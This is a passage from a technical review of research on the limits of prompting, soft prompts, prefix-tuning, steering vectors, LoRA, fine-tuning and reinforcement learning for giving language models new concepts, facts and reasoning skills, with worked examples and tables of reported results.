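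A prompt for this model is a series of invented flips placed before the real ones, so it can only add to the counts. That is enough to imitate a single coin with a bias of 0.2. If the prompt contains 200 heads and 800 tails, the model's first forecast is 201/1,002, or 0.20. After eight heads in ten real flips, the forecast rises only to 0.21, while a forecaster who knew the bias would stay at 0.20.

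Now suppose the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After eight heads and two tails, the odds are 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, and the ideal forecast is almost exactly 0.80. The table compares this ideal with the model's forecasts under three prompts.

| Real flips so far | Ideal forecast | No prompt | Prompt of 5 heads, 5 tails | Prompt of 8 heads, 2 tails |
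|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2 heads in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The balanced prompt makes the model slow to respond to the real flips. The prompt with mostly heads improves the forecasts if the coin's bias is 0.8 and worsens them if it is 0.2. No other combination of counts solves the problem, because the model's distribution over the bias always has a single peak, while the ideal forecaster's has two with nothing in between. Without a prompt, the forecasts approach the ideal after many flips, so most of the loss comes early.

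Some models can be prompted to produce mixtures. Genewein and colleagues show that a model trained only on coins of two biases can predict a mixture of the two if the prompt is balanced. They also construct an artificial model that runs its prompt as a program for computing the desired mixture. Similarly, if a particular kind of uncertainty is common in a language model's training text, the model may learn it as a separate task, which a prompt could then select.

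### What soft prompts and weight updates achieved

Genewein and colleagues then tested the theory on a small transformer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. For the single coin with a bias of 0.2, they tried all 64 possible prompts of six flips, and none gave ideal forecasts because the prompts were too short. One head and five tails, for example, produce a starting forecast of 0.25 instead of 0.2.

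A soft prompt of six optimised vectors did reach the ideal with both networks. None of the vectors matched a real flip, and they put the networks into internal states that no sequence of six flips could produce. The forecasts stayed good even on sequences four times as long as those used to optimise the prompt.

For the coin with two possible biases, soft prompts improved the forecasts but did not reach the ideal, even when lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors. Tuning all of the transformer's weights reached it, and so did LoRA. Some forms of weight tuning also succeeded with the LSTM. The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real flips, so it did not guarantee that soft prompts would fail.

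The Bayesian theory does not explain another result. Soft prompts brought a transformer with random weights fairly close to ideal forecasts for the two-bias coin, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. That network had not learned any tasks for a prompt to select. The theory describes what a prompt can do through the way a model has learned to use evidence, but optimised vectors can also exploit the network's arithmetic directly.

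### Why a prefix leaves attention ratios unchanged

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) makes a separate argument based on how attention works. It analyses prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors before the input at every attention layer, not just the first. Any ordinary or soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix of this kind, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

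In each attention head, token i gives token j a score sᵢⱼ, and the softmax turns the scores into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢᵣ), summed over all the tokens r

A prefix of one vector, with score sᵢ₀, adds a term to the denominator but leaves every other score alone. If the prefix receives a share pᵢ of token i's attention, the new shares are

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − pᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ

The factor 1 − pᵢ is the same for every j, so it cancels when one share is divided by another. Suppose a token divides its attention among three others in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that within the layer. A weight update can, because it changes the scores themselves.

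The effect on the layer's output is equally restricted. If tᵢ is the original output at token i, the output with the prefix is

t′ᵢ = pᵢ · b + (1 − pᵢ) · tᵢ

where b is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The text determines how much of b the layer adds, but not its direction. This makes a prefix rather like a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. A longer prefix can push in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used this freedom, because tokens divided their attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input.

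In one experiment, a very small transformer with a single layer and a single attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best trained prefix scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not redirect its attention to the largest.

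Another model learned four tasks from equal amounts of data: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Without a prefix, nothing in the input indicated which task to do, and the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A separate prefix for each task raised accuracy to between 90 and 98%. The prefix selects one task from the mixture the model learned, much as Genewein and colleagues describe.

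### What changes in a deeper model

The ratios stay fixed only if the layer receives the same input as before. That holds at the first layer. Later layers receive activations that the prefix has already changed, so their attention can change too. Leaving out everything except attention, Petrov and colleagues calculate the second layer's score for tokens i and j as t′ᵢᵀHt′ⱼ, where H is a fixed matrix. Substituting the formula for t′ gives four terms:

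pᵢpⱼ · bᵀHb + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) · tᵢᵀHb + pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) · bᵀHtⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) · tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The third term depends on the content of token j, so a prefix can make some kinds of token attract more attention. The last term measures how well the two tokens match, and the prefix only rescales it. Through these terms, a prefix could increase attention to all verbs, for example, but could not introduce a new rule about which verb belongs with which noun. The layers between attention steps are nonlinear and allow more complicated effects, so the calculation does not establish what a full model can do.

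Petrov and colleagues tested a deeper model on two tasks it had not seen in training. The first, sorting the digits and then adding one, combines two skills the model already had, and a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% accuracy. The second, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1), requires counting, which none of the training tasks involved. The prefix reached 1% on this task, while a LoRA update with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92%.

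That update changed only the feed-forward networks, so fixed attention weights cannot be the whole reason the prefix failed. The prefix could shift activations, but it could not change how the feed-forward networks processed them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, report that prefixes perform badly in modern language models even though they substantially change attention patterns. They attribute this to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. If every token received the same score, a prefix of 10 vectors would get 10% of the attention alongside 90 input tokens, but only 1% alongside 990. A prefix strong enough to matter in a long text may take too much attention from the input in a short one.

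A failed prefix, like a failed steering vector, is weak evidence that a model lacks something. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires, but the results in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* make this doubtful. On one set of classification problems, with a single training example per class, Llama 2 7B Chat reached 21% accuracy with prefix-tuning and 67% with LoRA. One example per class is unlikely to teach a model much that is new, so the model probably already had most of the skills it needed and the prefix failed to bring them out.

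### Transformers that a prompt can program

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for soft prompts and functions whose output changes smoothly with the input.

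In the second proof, the researchers divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite though enormous number of functions from one to the other. They number these functions and build a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt is then the number of the function to use. Petrov and colleagues have a simpler construction, in which one soft vector contains a table of the right answer to every input, and the transformer looks the answer up.

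These theorems prove that a transformer exists whose prompts work, and the researchers choose its weights to make that true. A developer's model gets its weights from training on text, which doesn't guarantee that it processes prompts as programs or as entries in a list. For the same reason, Petrov and colleagues see no contradiction between these theorems and their own limits. Their lookup model only fetches entries from a table, so it never needs a new attention pattern.

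Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a limit on prompting a single transformer layer with given weights. Under mild conditions, they construct two training examples that no prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce together. The two inputs end in the same token but require different outputs there. A prompt contributes a vector in the same direction at that token in both cases, and only its size can differ. The researchers choose the examples so that no single direction moves both outputs to their targets.

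In a test with vectors of 10 numbers, lengthening the soft prompt reduced the error only up to a point. Tuning the feed-forward network, fully or with LoRA, reduced the error almost to zero. The researchers did not extend this construction to models with several layers, where a prompt has more ways to affect the result.

Real language models may be universal in a weaker sense. Genewein and colleagues cite arguments that existing models are universal in principle, because a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can follow a program. But someone still has to write the program, and nobody knows how to write complete rules for a concept such as sarcasm, which is one reason for training models on examples. Genewein and colleagues also show that a prompt can steer an ideal universal predictor towards any computable task, though the known method may require extremely long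 prompts. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

### Limits on prompts made of real tokens

Soft prompts can produce behaviour that ordinary prompts cannot. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign one reply to each possible one-token input. An ordinary one-token prompt can select at most three of them, whereas a one-vector soft prompt can select any of the 27 in a suitably built transformer. Petrov and colleagues also found a difference in a trained model, LLaMA-7B. They tried each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. They got 46,812 by varying a single soft-prompt vector, and had not exhausted the possibilities.

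Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove several limits on hard prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, including one for prompts much shorter than the required answer. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are 1,111 prompts of up to three tokens and a million answers of exactly six. For any given query, each prompt can give at most one answer a probability above 50%, so at least 998,889 answers can't get above 50% with any of these prompts. The same argument holds for any vocabulary once the answer is long enough. A short prompt therefore can't make the model produce arbitrary new content, although it can still bring out long answers that the model already tends to produce.

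Prompts can also fail by being too long relative to the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any given transformer, a prompt beyond a certain length produces nearly the same probability of a given answer for any two queries with the same length and last token. The query competes with the prompt for attention and becomes too small a part of the input to matter.

The theorem does not give the length at which this happens in a real model, and that length may be far beyond ordinary use. In experiments described below, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately copied labels from tables in prompts that averaged about 33,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers and tasks.

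Even if a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length achieves a given accuracy is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so the result concerns the worst case and does not rule out finding good prompts in practice.

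A prompt that works on a developer's test examples can also fail on new ones. Let N be the number of examples, L the maximum length of the prompt and T the size of the vocabulary. With probability 1 − δ, the success rates on the examples and on new cases differ by at most

(√(8L·ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5·ln(1/δ))) / √N

Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 183,000 examples for a prompt of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Few developers have that many. The guarantee has to cover every possible prompt, including nonsense that happens to fit the examples, so a sensible instruction written by a person should need far fewer. The bound is a better warning about prompts found by automatically searching huge numbers of token sequences.

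### Putting the concept in the prompt

A developer can try to get around a missing concept by explaining it in the prompt. The Bayesian account allows for this, because reading a definition and applying it is itself a task. Training data contain many glossaries, rule books and worked exercises, so a model can learn this task and do it with a definition it has never seen.

Whether a definition in the prompt works should depend on the skills needed to apply it. An insurer could define a "stale" claim as one filed more than 90 days after the loss, and the model would only need to read dates and subtract. This resembles the digit task that combined sorting with adding one. A definition that requires a skill the model lacks is more like the counting task, and repeating or rewording the definition will not supply the skill. For instance, Petrov and colleagues expect that a model will fail to translate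 into a language it has never seen even if the prompt contains many translated sentences, though they did not test this.

A prompt can supply missing facts more easily than missing skills, because the model only has to find the fact and copy it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested this kind of lookup in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, without tools or code, tables of numbers in which one column contained the correct answer. The model found the right column and copied it almost perfectly, even among about 60 others.

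Supplying facts in the prompt may work better than training the model on them. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence, including a controlled study by Lampinen and colleagues (2025), that models often generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from information learned through weight updates. But the prompt has to contain every fact the model might need, which takes up space. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* cites a theorem by Meyer and colleagues showing that a model can take in only a limited amount of new information from a prompt.

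### Learning a concept from labelled examples

Some concepts are hard to define in words. An editor may recognise a paragraph that drags without being able to say why, and can then offer only examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki's other experiments tested whether a model can learn a category from examples alone. They used numbers rather than prose so they could compare the model with standard statistical methods given exactly the same information.

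Claude could often label new points from examples in the prompt when each example had only two numbers. The researchers gave it 60 labelled points from patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards, and asked it to label a grid of 400 new points. Its labels matched those of a standard distance-based method 91.6% of the time. It could not have memorized these particular points in training, so it was using the examples.

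Claude lost this ability as the number of columns grew. Garnelo and Czarnecki converted real datasets into versions with different numbers of columns, where each column was a random weighted sum of the original ones. Eight standard methods did as well or better with more columns, while Claude did worse. By about 16 columns, it was usually no better than always guessing the most common label. The same happened when they spread the two-number patterns over as many as 64 columns, even though this made the underlying patterns no more complicated.

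Making the categories easier to separate did not solve the problem. The researchers moved the two categories apart in steps until a flat boundary could divide them completely. Even at full separation, Claude scored only about 0.4 on a scale where 0 means guessing the most common label and 1 means matching the best standard method on the original data. The standard methods succeeded. Claude also failed on an artificial dataset that was linearly separable by construction once it had enough columns. Logistic regression, the method behind many linear probes, handles such data easily. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer answers at a time made no difference.

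A model can therefore be unable to use a concept even when that concept is linearly separable in the prompt's examples. The result comes mainly from one model without tools. A model that could write and run code could fit a logistic regression itself without changing its weights. Tables of numbers are also far from ordinary language, so a model might not do as badly with labelled paragraphs.

A model can also appear to learn a concept from examples in the prompt when it had already learned it in training. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one category from the prompt and asked the model to label cases from that category. A method that relied only on the prompt would get all of them wrong, because it would never have seen the correct label. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets, about irises and breast cancer, so it must have learned them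 in training. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt has taught a concept needs to test it with a concept that the model could not have learned in training.

What a model already knows can also limit prompting. Petrov and colleagues cite a finding by Kossen and colleagues that examples in a prompt cannot fully override preferences from pretraining. A new definition of a familiar word may therefore be harder to teach than an invented word, because the model starts with a strong preference for the familiar meaning.

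### When naming the concept does not separate it

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested whether a prompt changes how well a model separates two categories internally. They ran 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT, an older model. For each tweet, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. They then divided the typical distance between the categories by the typical distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

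The ratio was 1.01 for hate speech in both models, compared with 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B for sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare. The researchers then put the same instruction before every tweet, to classify the text as hate speech or not, but the separation did not improve. A second measure, which compares how the activations spread within each category, fell slightly in GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.416 to 0.389. Ponde and colleagues suggest that an identical instruction pulls all the activations towards the same region, which is consistent with the formula for a prefix's effect on attention.

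This is weak evidence that prompting cannot help with hate speech. The average over a whole tweet can hide a distinction that the model makes at only a few tokens, or only at the end of the prompt, just before it answers. The researchers did not train a probe or check whether GPT-OSS-20B classified the tweets correctly, and they tried only one form of instruction. That instruction named hate speech without defining it, so the experiment could not show whether a definition or well-chosen examples would have separated the categories. The labels are also debatable. One tweet in the hateful category only demands, with a swear word, ten good reasons to vote for Donald Trump.

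## When do the weights have to change?

A model needs new weights when a task depends on a computation that no prompt or added vector can make the existing weights perform. This is hard to check from a model's behavior because training often brings out something the model could already do, and some fine-tuned models have learned little more than a steering vector. Training can also teach new facts and skills, but models often struggle to use the facts flexibly, and researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities.

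### A constant shift and a low-rank update

Consider a layer that turns an activation h into Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Steering after this layer gives

Wh + b + αv

As Xu and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to changing the bias from b to b + αv. The shift is the same for every input. A LoRA update instead replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are the two thin matrices that training adjusts, and the output becomes

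Wh + b + BAh

In the simplest case, B is a single column and A a single row, so A·h is one number and the update adds B multiplied by that number. A then works like a probe, and B like a steering vector scaled by how strongly the probe detects its feature.

In the two-number model from the first section, h1 distinguishes letters from text messages, h2 represents formality, and the score for "Dear" is 2·h1. Steering by (1.5, 0) raises that score by 3 on every input. A weight update with B = 3 and A = (0, 1) instead adds 3·h2, so the change depends on how formal the input is.

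| Message | Original score | After the constant shift | After the low-rank update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal letter | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Formal text message | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Casual letter | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Casual text message | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The shift makes "Dear" more likely in every reply, while the update does so only for formal messages.

That update changes what the output reads. An update to an earlier layer can also change which features the model computes. Take the earlier variant in which a message is formal when h1 and h2 have the same sign. Two feed-forward units with input weights of zero ignore both numbers, and no vector added to the activations can change that. If training gives the units the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unit keeps only the positive part of its result, their sum is

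max(0, h1 + h2) + max(0, −h1 − h2)

This equals 2 for every formal message and 0 for every casual one, so the next layer can read formality directly. Even this update has rank one, because the second row of weights is the negative of the first.

In a full-sized model, a constant vector can have different effects on different texts, but the existing weights determine how those effects vary. Training can also change how they vary.

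### Turning a prompt into weights

A prompt has the same effect as a weight update that changes from token to token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, build on a proof of this. Suppose that at some token, attention produces the vector a without an instruction and a + δ with it. The next weight matrix W turns the second vector into W(a + δ). The model can get the same result without the instruction if W becomes

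W + (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so the added term turns a into Wδ. This is a rank-one update, but a and δ differ at every token, so a developer would have to recompute it each time.

To store an instruction permanently, Mazzawi and colleagues replace these changing updates with one fixed vector and one fixed matrix per layer. The vector is the average of δ over many tokens, which makes it a difference of means between runs with and without the instruction. They fit the matrix by least squares. They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B:

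| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the stored update |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic updates needed only ten examples. In the first four rows, the weights changed but the model learned no new skill, since it already showed the skill when given only the instruction. The invented pairs were new information, and the model recalled them less reliably when the questions had a different format from those used to compute the update.

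### Training a few numbers

Some methods keep the model frozen and train only a small addition to it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. It reports gains close to those of full fine-tuning for nearly every model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. The paper concludes that the base models already had the skills, but it assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features, which the experiment didn't test.

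*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to testing this, although it studies image and video generators. In three of four models, vectors recovered about as much of the gain from reinforcement learning as a LoRA update with the same number of parameters. In the fourth, they recovered 111.9% of the gain and the LoRA update 69.7%. The vectors did worse at drawing six fictional people whom the base model could not draw. They recovered 68 to 83% of the improvement in likeness from ordinary fine-tuning, and a LoRA update of the same size recovered more. LoRA's input-dependent update therefore helped most when the model had something new to learn. The vectors still achieved most of the improvement, perhaps because a new face combines features the model can already draw.

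A developer can also invent a word and train its embedding, the vector the model looks up when it reads that word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B Instruct two such words, "\~short" for answers under 50 words and "\~kidmode" for answers suited to young schoolchildren. They trained on 1,030 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and added requests such as "Give me a \~short answer" to new questions. They also fine-tuned the model on the same answers with LoRA. The table shows how much of the gap between the base model and the training answers each method closed.

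| Method | Trained parameters | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written instruction | 0 | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 4,096 | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 3,407,872 | −16.5% | 60.3% |

The negative LoRA score comes mainly from answers that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. When measured by median length instead of average length, LoRA closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues did not look for the best LoRA settings, so the comparison doesn't show that new words are generally better than LoRA.

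The written instruction worked about as well as the new word, or better, so the model already had both concepts. Park and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, who trained a new word for single-sentence answers. When asked for a synonym, the model gave "lack", and asking it for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. An ordinary word could produce a similar effect, though few people would have thought to try it.

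Another option is to take the steering vector from a model that knows more about the subject. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTSTEER*, did this with models specialised in medicine, finance and mathematics. They looked for a direction that distinguished texts in the specialist's field from other texts, and used a small network to convert it to the target model's activation size where necessary. They then added it to the target's activations. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

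| Field | Llama alone | Fine-tuned Llama | Llama with the specialist's vector | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 52.0 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 76.6 |
| Finance | 46.0 | 55.7 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

In medicine, the vector closed only a fifth of the gap between Llama and the specialist, so most of the specialist's knowledge did not transfer. Even the gains may not come from transferred knowledge. On one of the four-option mathematics tests, the specialist scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing, yet its vector raised Llama's score from 25.5% to 32.0%. The vector more likely helped Llama use knowledge it already had or give its answer in the expected form.

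### Fine-tuning that acts like steering

Ordinary fine-tuning can also amount to little more than adding a vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what LoRA updates added to a model's activations at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. LoRA could have made the direction of the added vectors depend on the text, but they nearly all lay along the same line, although their size and sign could vary.

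In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a model that it loved a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal from the output, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers with LoRA. The copy often acquired the same preference.

Fine-tuning shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction as the original instruction did. Blank and colleagues produced the preference without fine-tuning by adding that shift to the original model's activations. Undoing the shift in the fine-tuned copy removed over half of the effect.

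The steering effect also predicted which preferences the copy would learn, with a correlation of 0.752 across 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect, and fine-tuning on the numbers did not produce the preference either. Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents these preferences only weakly. If they are right, a weak representation can limit some kinds of training as well as steering.

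This result shows that a model can behave differently after training without having learned a new concept, so successful fine-tuning does not prove that the concept was missing. It does not show that all fine-tuning works this way. The training was unusual because a model can't learn anything about animals from numbers. Subliminal learning also occurred only with low-rank training, and the copies learned steering vectors less consistently under full fine-tuning.

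### Teaching new facts

A model more clearly lacks facts that appear nowhere in its training data. A developer can put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them, but fine-tuning can damage what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues described this problem in 2024, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment. In the first one or two passes through the fine-tuning data, the model learned the question format and correctly answered up to 93% of questions about facts it already knew that were not in that data. As it began to learn the new facts, its accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers removed the new facts from the fine-tuning data, so the new facts caused the decline.

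Learning facts this way also takes repetition. In pretraining experiments, models learned most rare facts after about 10 to 100 exposures, but fine-tuning usually involves fewer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) treats one to five passes through the data as typical and uses 20 when the model must learn most of the unfamiliar facts.

Repeating a sentence may teach the model the sentence without teaching it to use the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared teaching invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by repeating one statement and by using varied examples (paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact). The test questions required applying the fact or combining it with others. After repetition, the models often gave answers that were only roughly right, so accuracy was 26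 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data. But it recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names and failed every question in a test of more advanced reasoning. Testing only questions like those in the training data would have missed both problems.

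When a model has only one passage to learn, putting the passage in the prompt often works better than training on it. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on questions about short passages. The model answered 87.7% of the questions correctly with the passage in the prompt, but only 47.3% after a single training step on the passage, without it in the prompt. More training steps might have narrowed the gap.

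The researchers also trained the model beforehand so that its answers after one update on a passage would match the correct answers. This raised accuracy to 58.6%, or to 72.0% when both this training and the update used LoRA. The model still had trouble using a fact in reverse. For example, after training on "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars", it had more trouble naming the first person on Mars than when the training sentence put the description first.

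### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning has caused the most disagreement over whether training adds abilities or makes the model use ones it already has more reliably. In the version with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The model never sees a solution written by anyone else, so it is unclear how it could learn to solve a problem it never solves by itself.

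Researchers often study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 2%, but its average pass@256 is 99.4%. Now suppose training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average pass@1 rises to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model does far better with one attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

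Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when they checked 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24.

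They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise pass@k at every k they tested. Those solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model had not produced itself.

The conclusion depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as solving a problem the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Few trained models could meet that standard. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model with unlimited attempts could eventually write almost anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit themselves to realistic numbers of attempts.

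Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even when its overall pass@256 falls. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise this figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. They found that, after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved some problems at least once in 256 attempts that it had previously failed every time, but a larger number changed from solved to unsolved.

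They also trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Because every attempt used in this training was wrong, the training could only make those wrong answers less likely. The extra successes may therefore have come from solutions the base model already produced very rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

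The results in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) are also open to both readings. During reinforcement learning, OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9% with 256. Probes for errors in the reasoning did not improve. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the knowledge was already there, which is plausible given the high starting point. But coverage rose slightly, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it fell.

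### Learning from rare successes

Stronger evidence for new skills comes from puzzles that do not appear in any training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a game about sorting robots by coloured patterns. Qwen3-4B failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help because no attempt earned a reward.

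The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and the model began to write occasional correct programs. After they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly. The trained model solved all 100 test puzzles. It probably did not invent everything it needed, because it could already program and partial credit guided its search. But the original model could not produce working solutions in any practical number of attempts.

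*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning produced gains beyond what a model learned by imitating its own successes. The problems' usual solutions were too long for the space available, so the model needed shortcuts. Training on the model's own correct answers worked faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving results on the hardest problems. The tests allowed only 16 attempts per problem, so they do not rule out that the original model could already solve these problems on very rare occasions.

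Search tasks, in which the model looks for information over several steps, may leave more room for new strategies. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved the best result among a search agent's attempts, for every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training with several rounds of interaction might overcome the limits they found.

These findings are easier to reconcile if reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, and usually learns nothing if all of them fail. With groups of 16 attempts, about 16 groups in 1,000 contain a success when the success rate is 1 in 1,000, but only one or two do when the rate is 1 in 10,000. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold in the expected number of groups containing a success when it trained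 a model on a simulated game. Above the threshold, the model discovered the new action and applied it to other rules, while below it the model kept its old behavior. The fitted threshold did not predict results for model sizes outside the experiment.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the idea while controlling all of the model's training data. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning improved its pass@1 on such problems but not its pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 steps.

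The model also needed some earlier exposure to the subject of the problems. In another experiment, problems in one setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, were rare or absent in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on that setting failed when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, training succeeded even on problems with 20 steps, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. For this model, 1% was about 100 million tokens, far more than most specialist concepts are likely to get.

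Developers can sometimes give reinforcement learning a starting point when a model never succeeds at a task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier versions of a search task let a model learn a version on which it had never earned a reward. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model first learned separate skills through fine-tuning and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. It generalised better than a model fine-tuned directly on combined problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise argues that a model may lack any complete solution but still have the parts needed to learn one.

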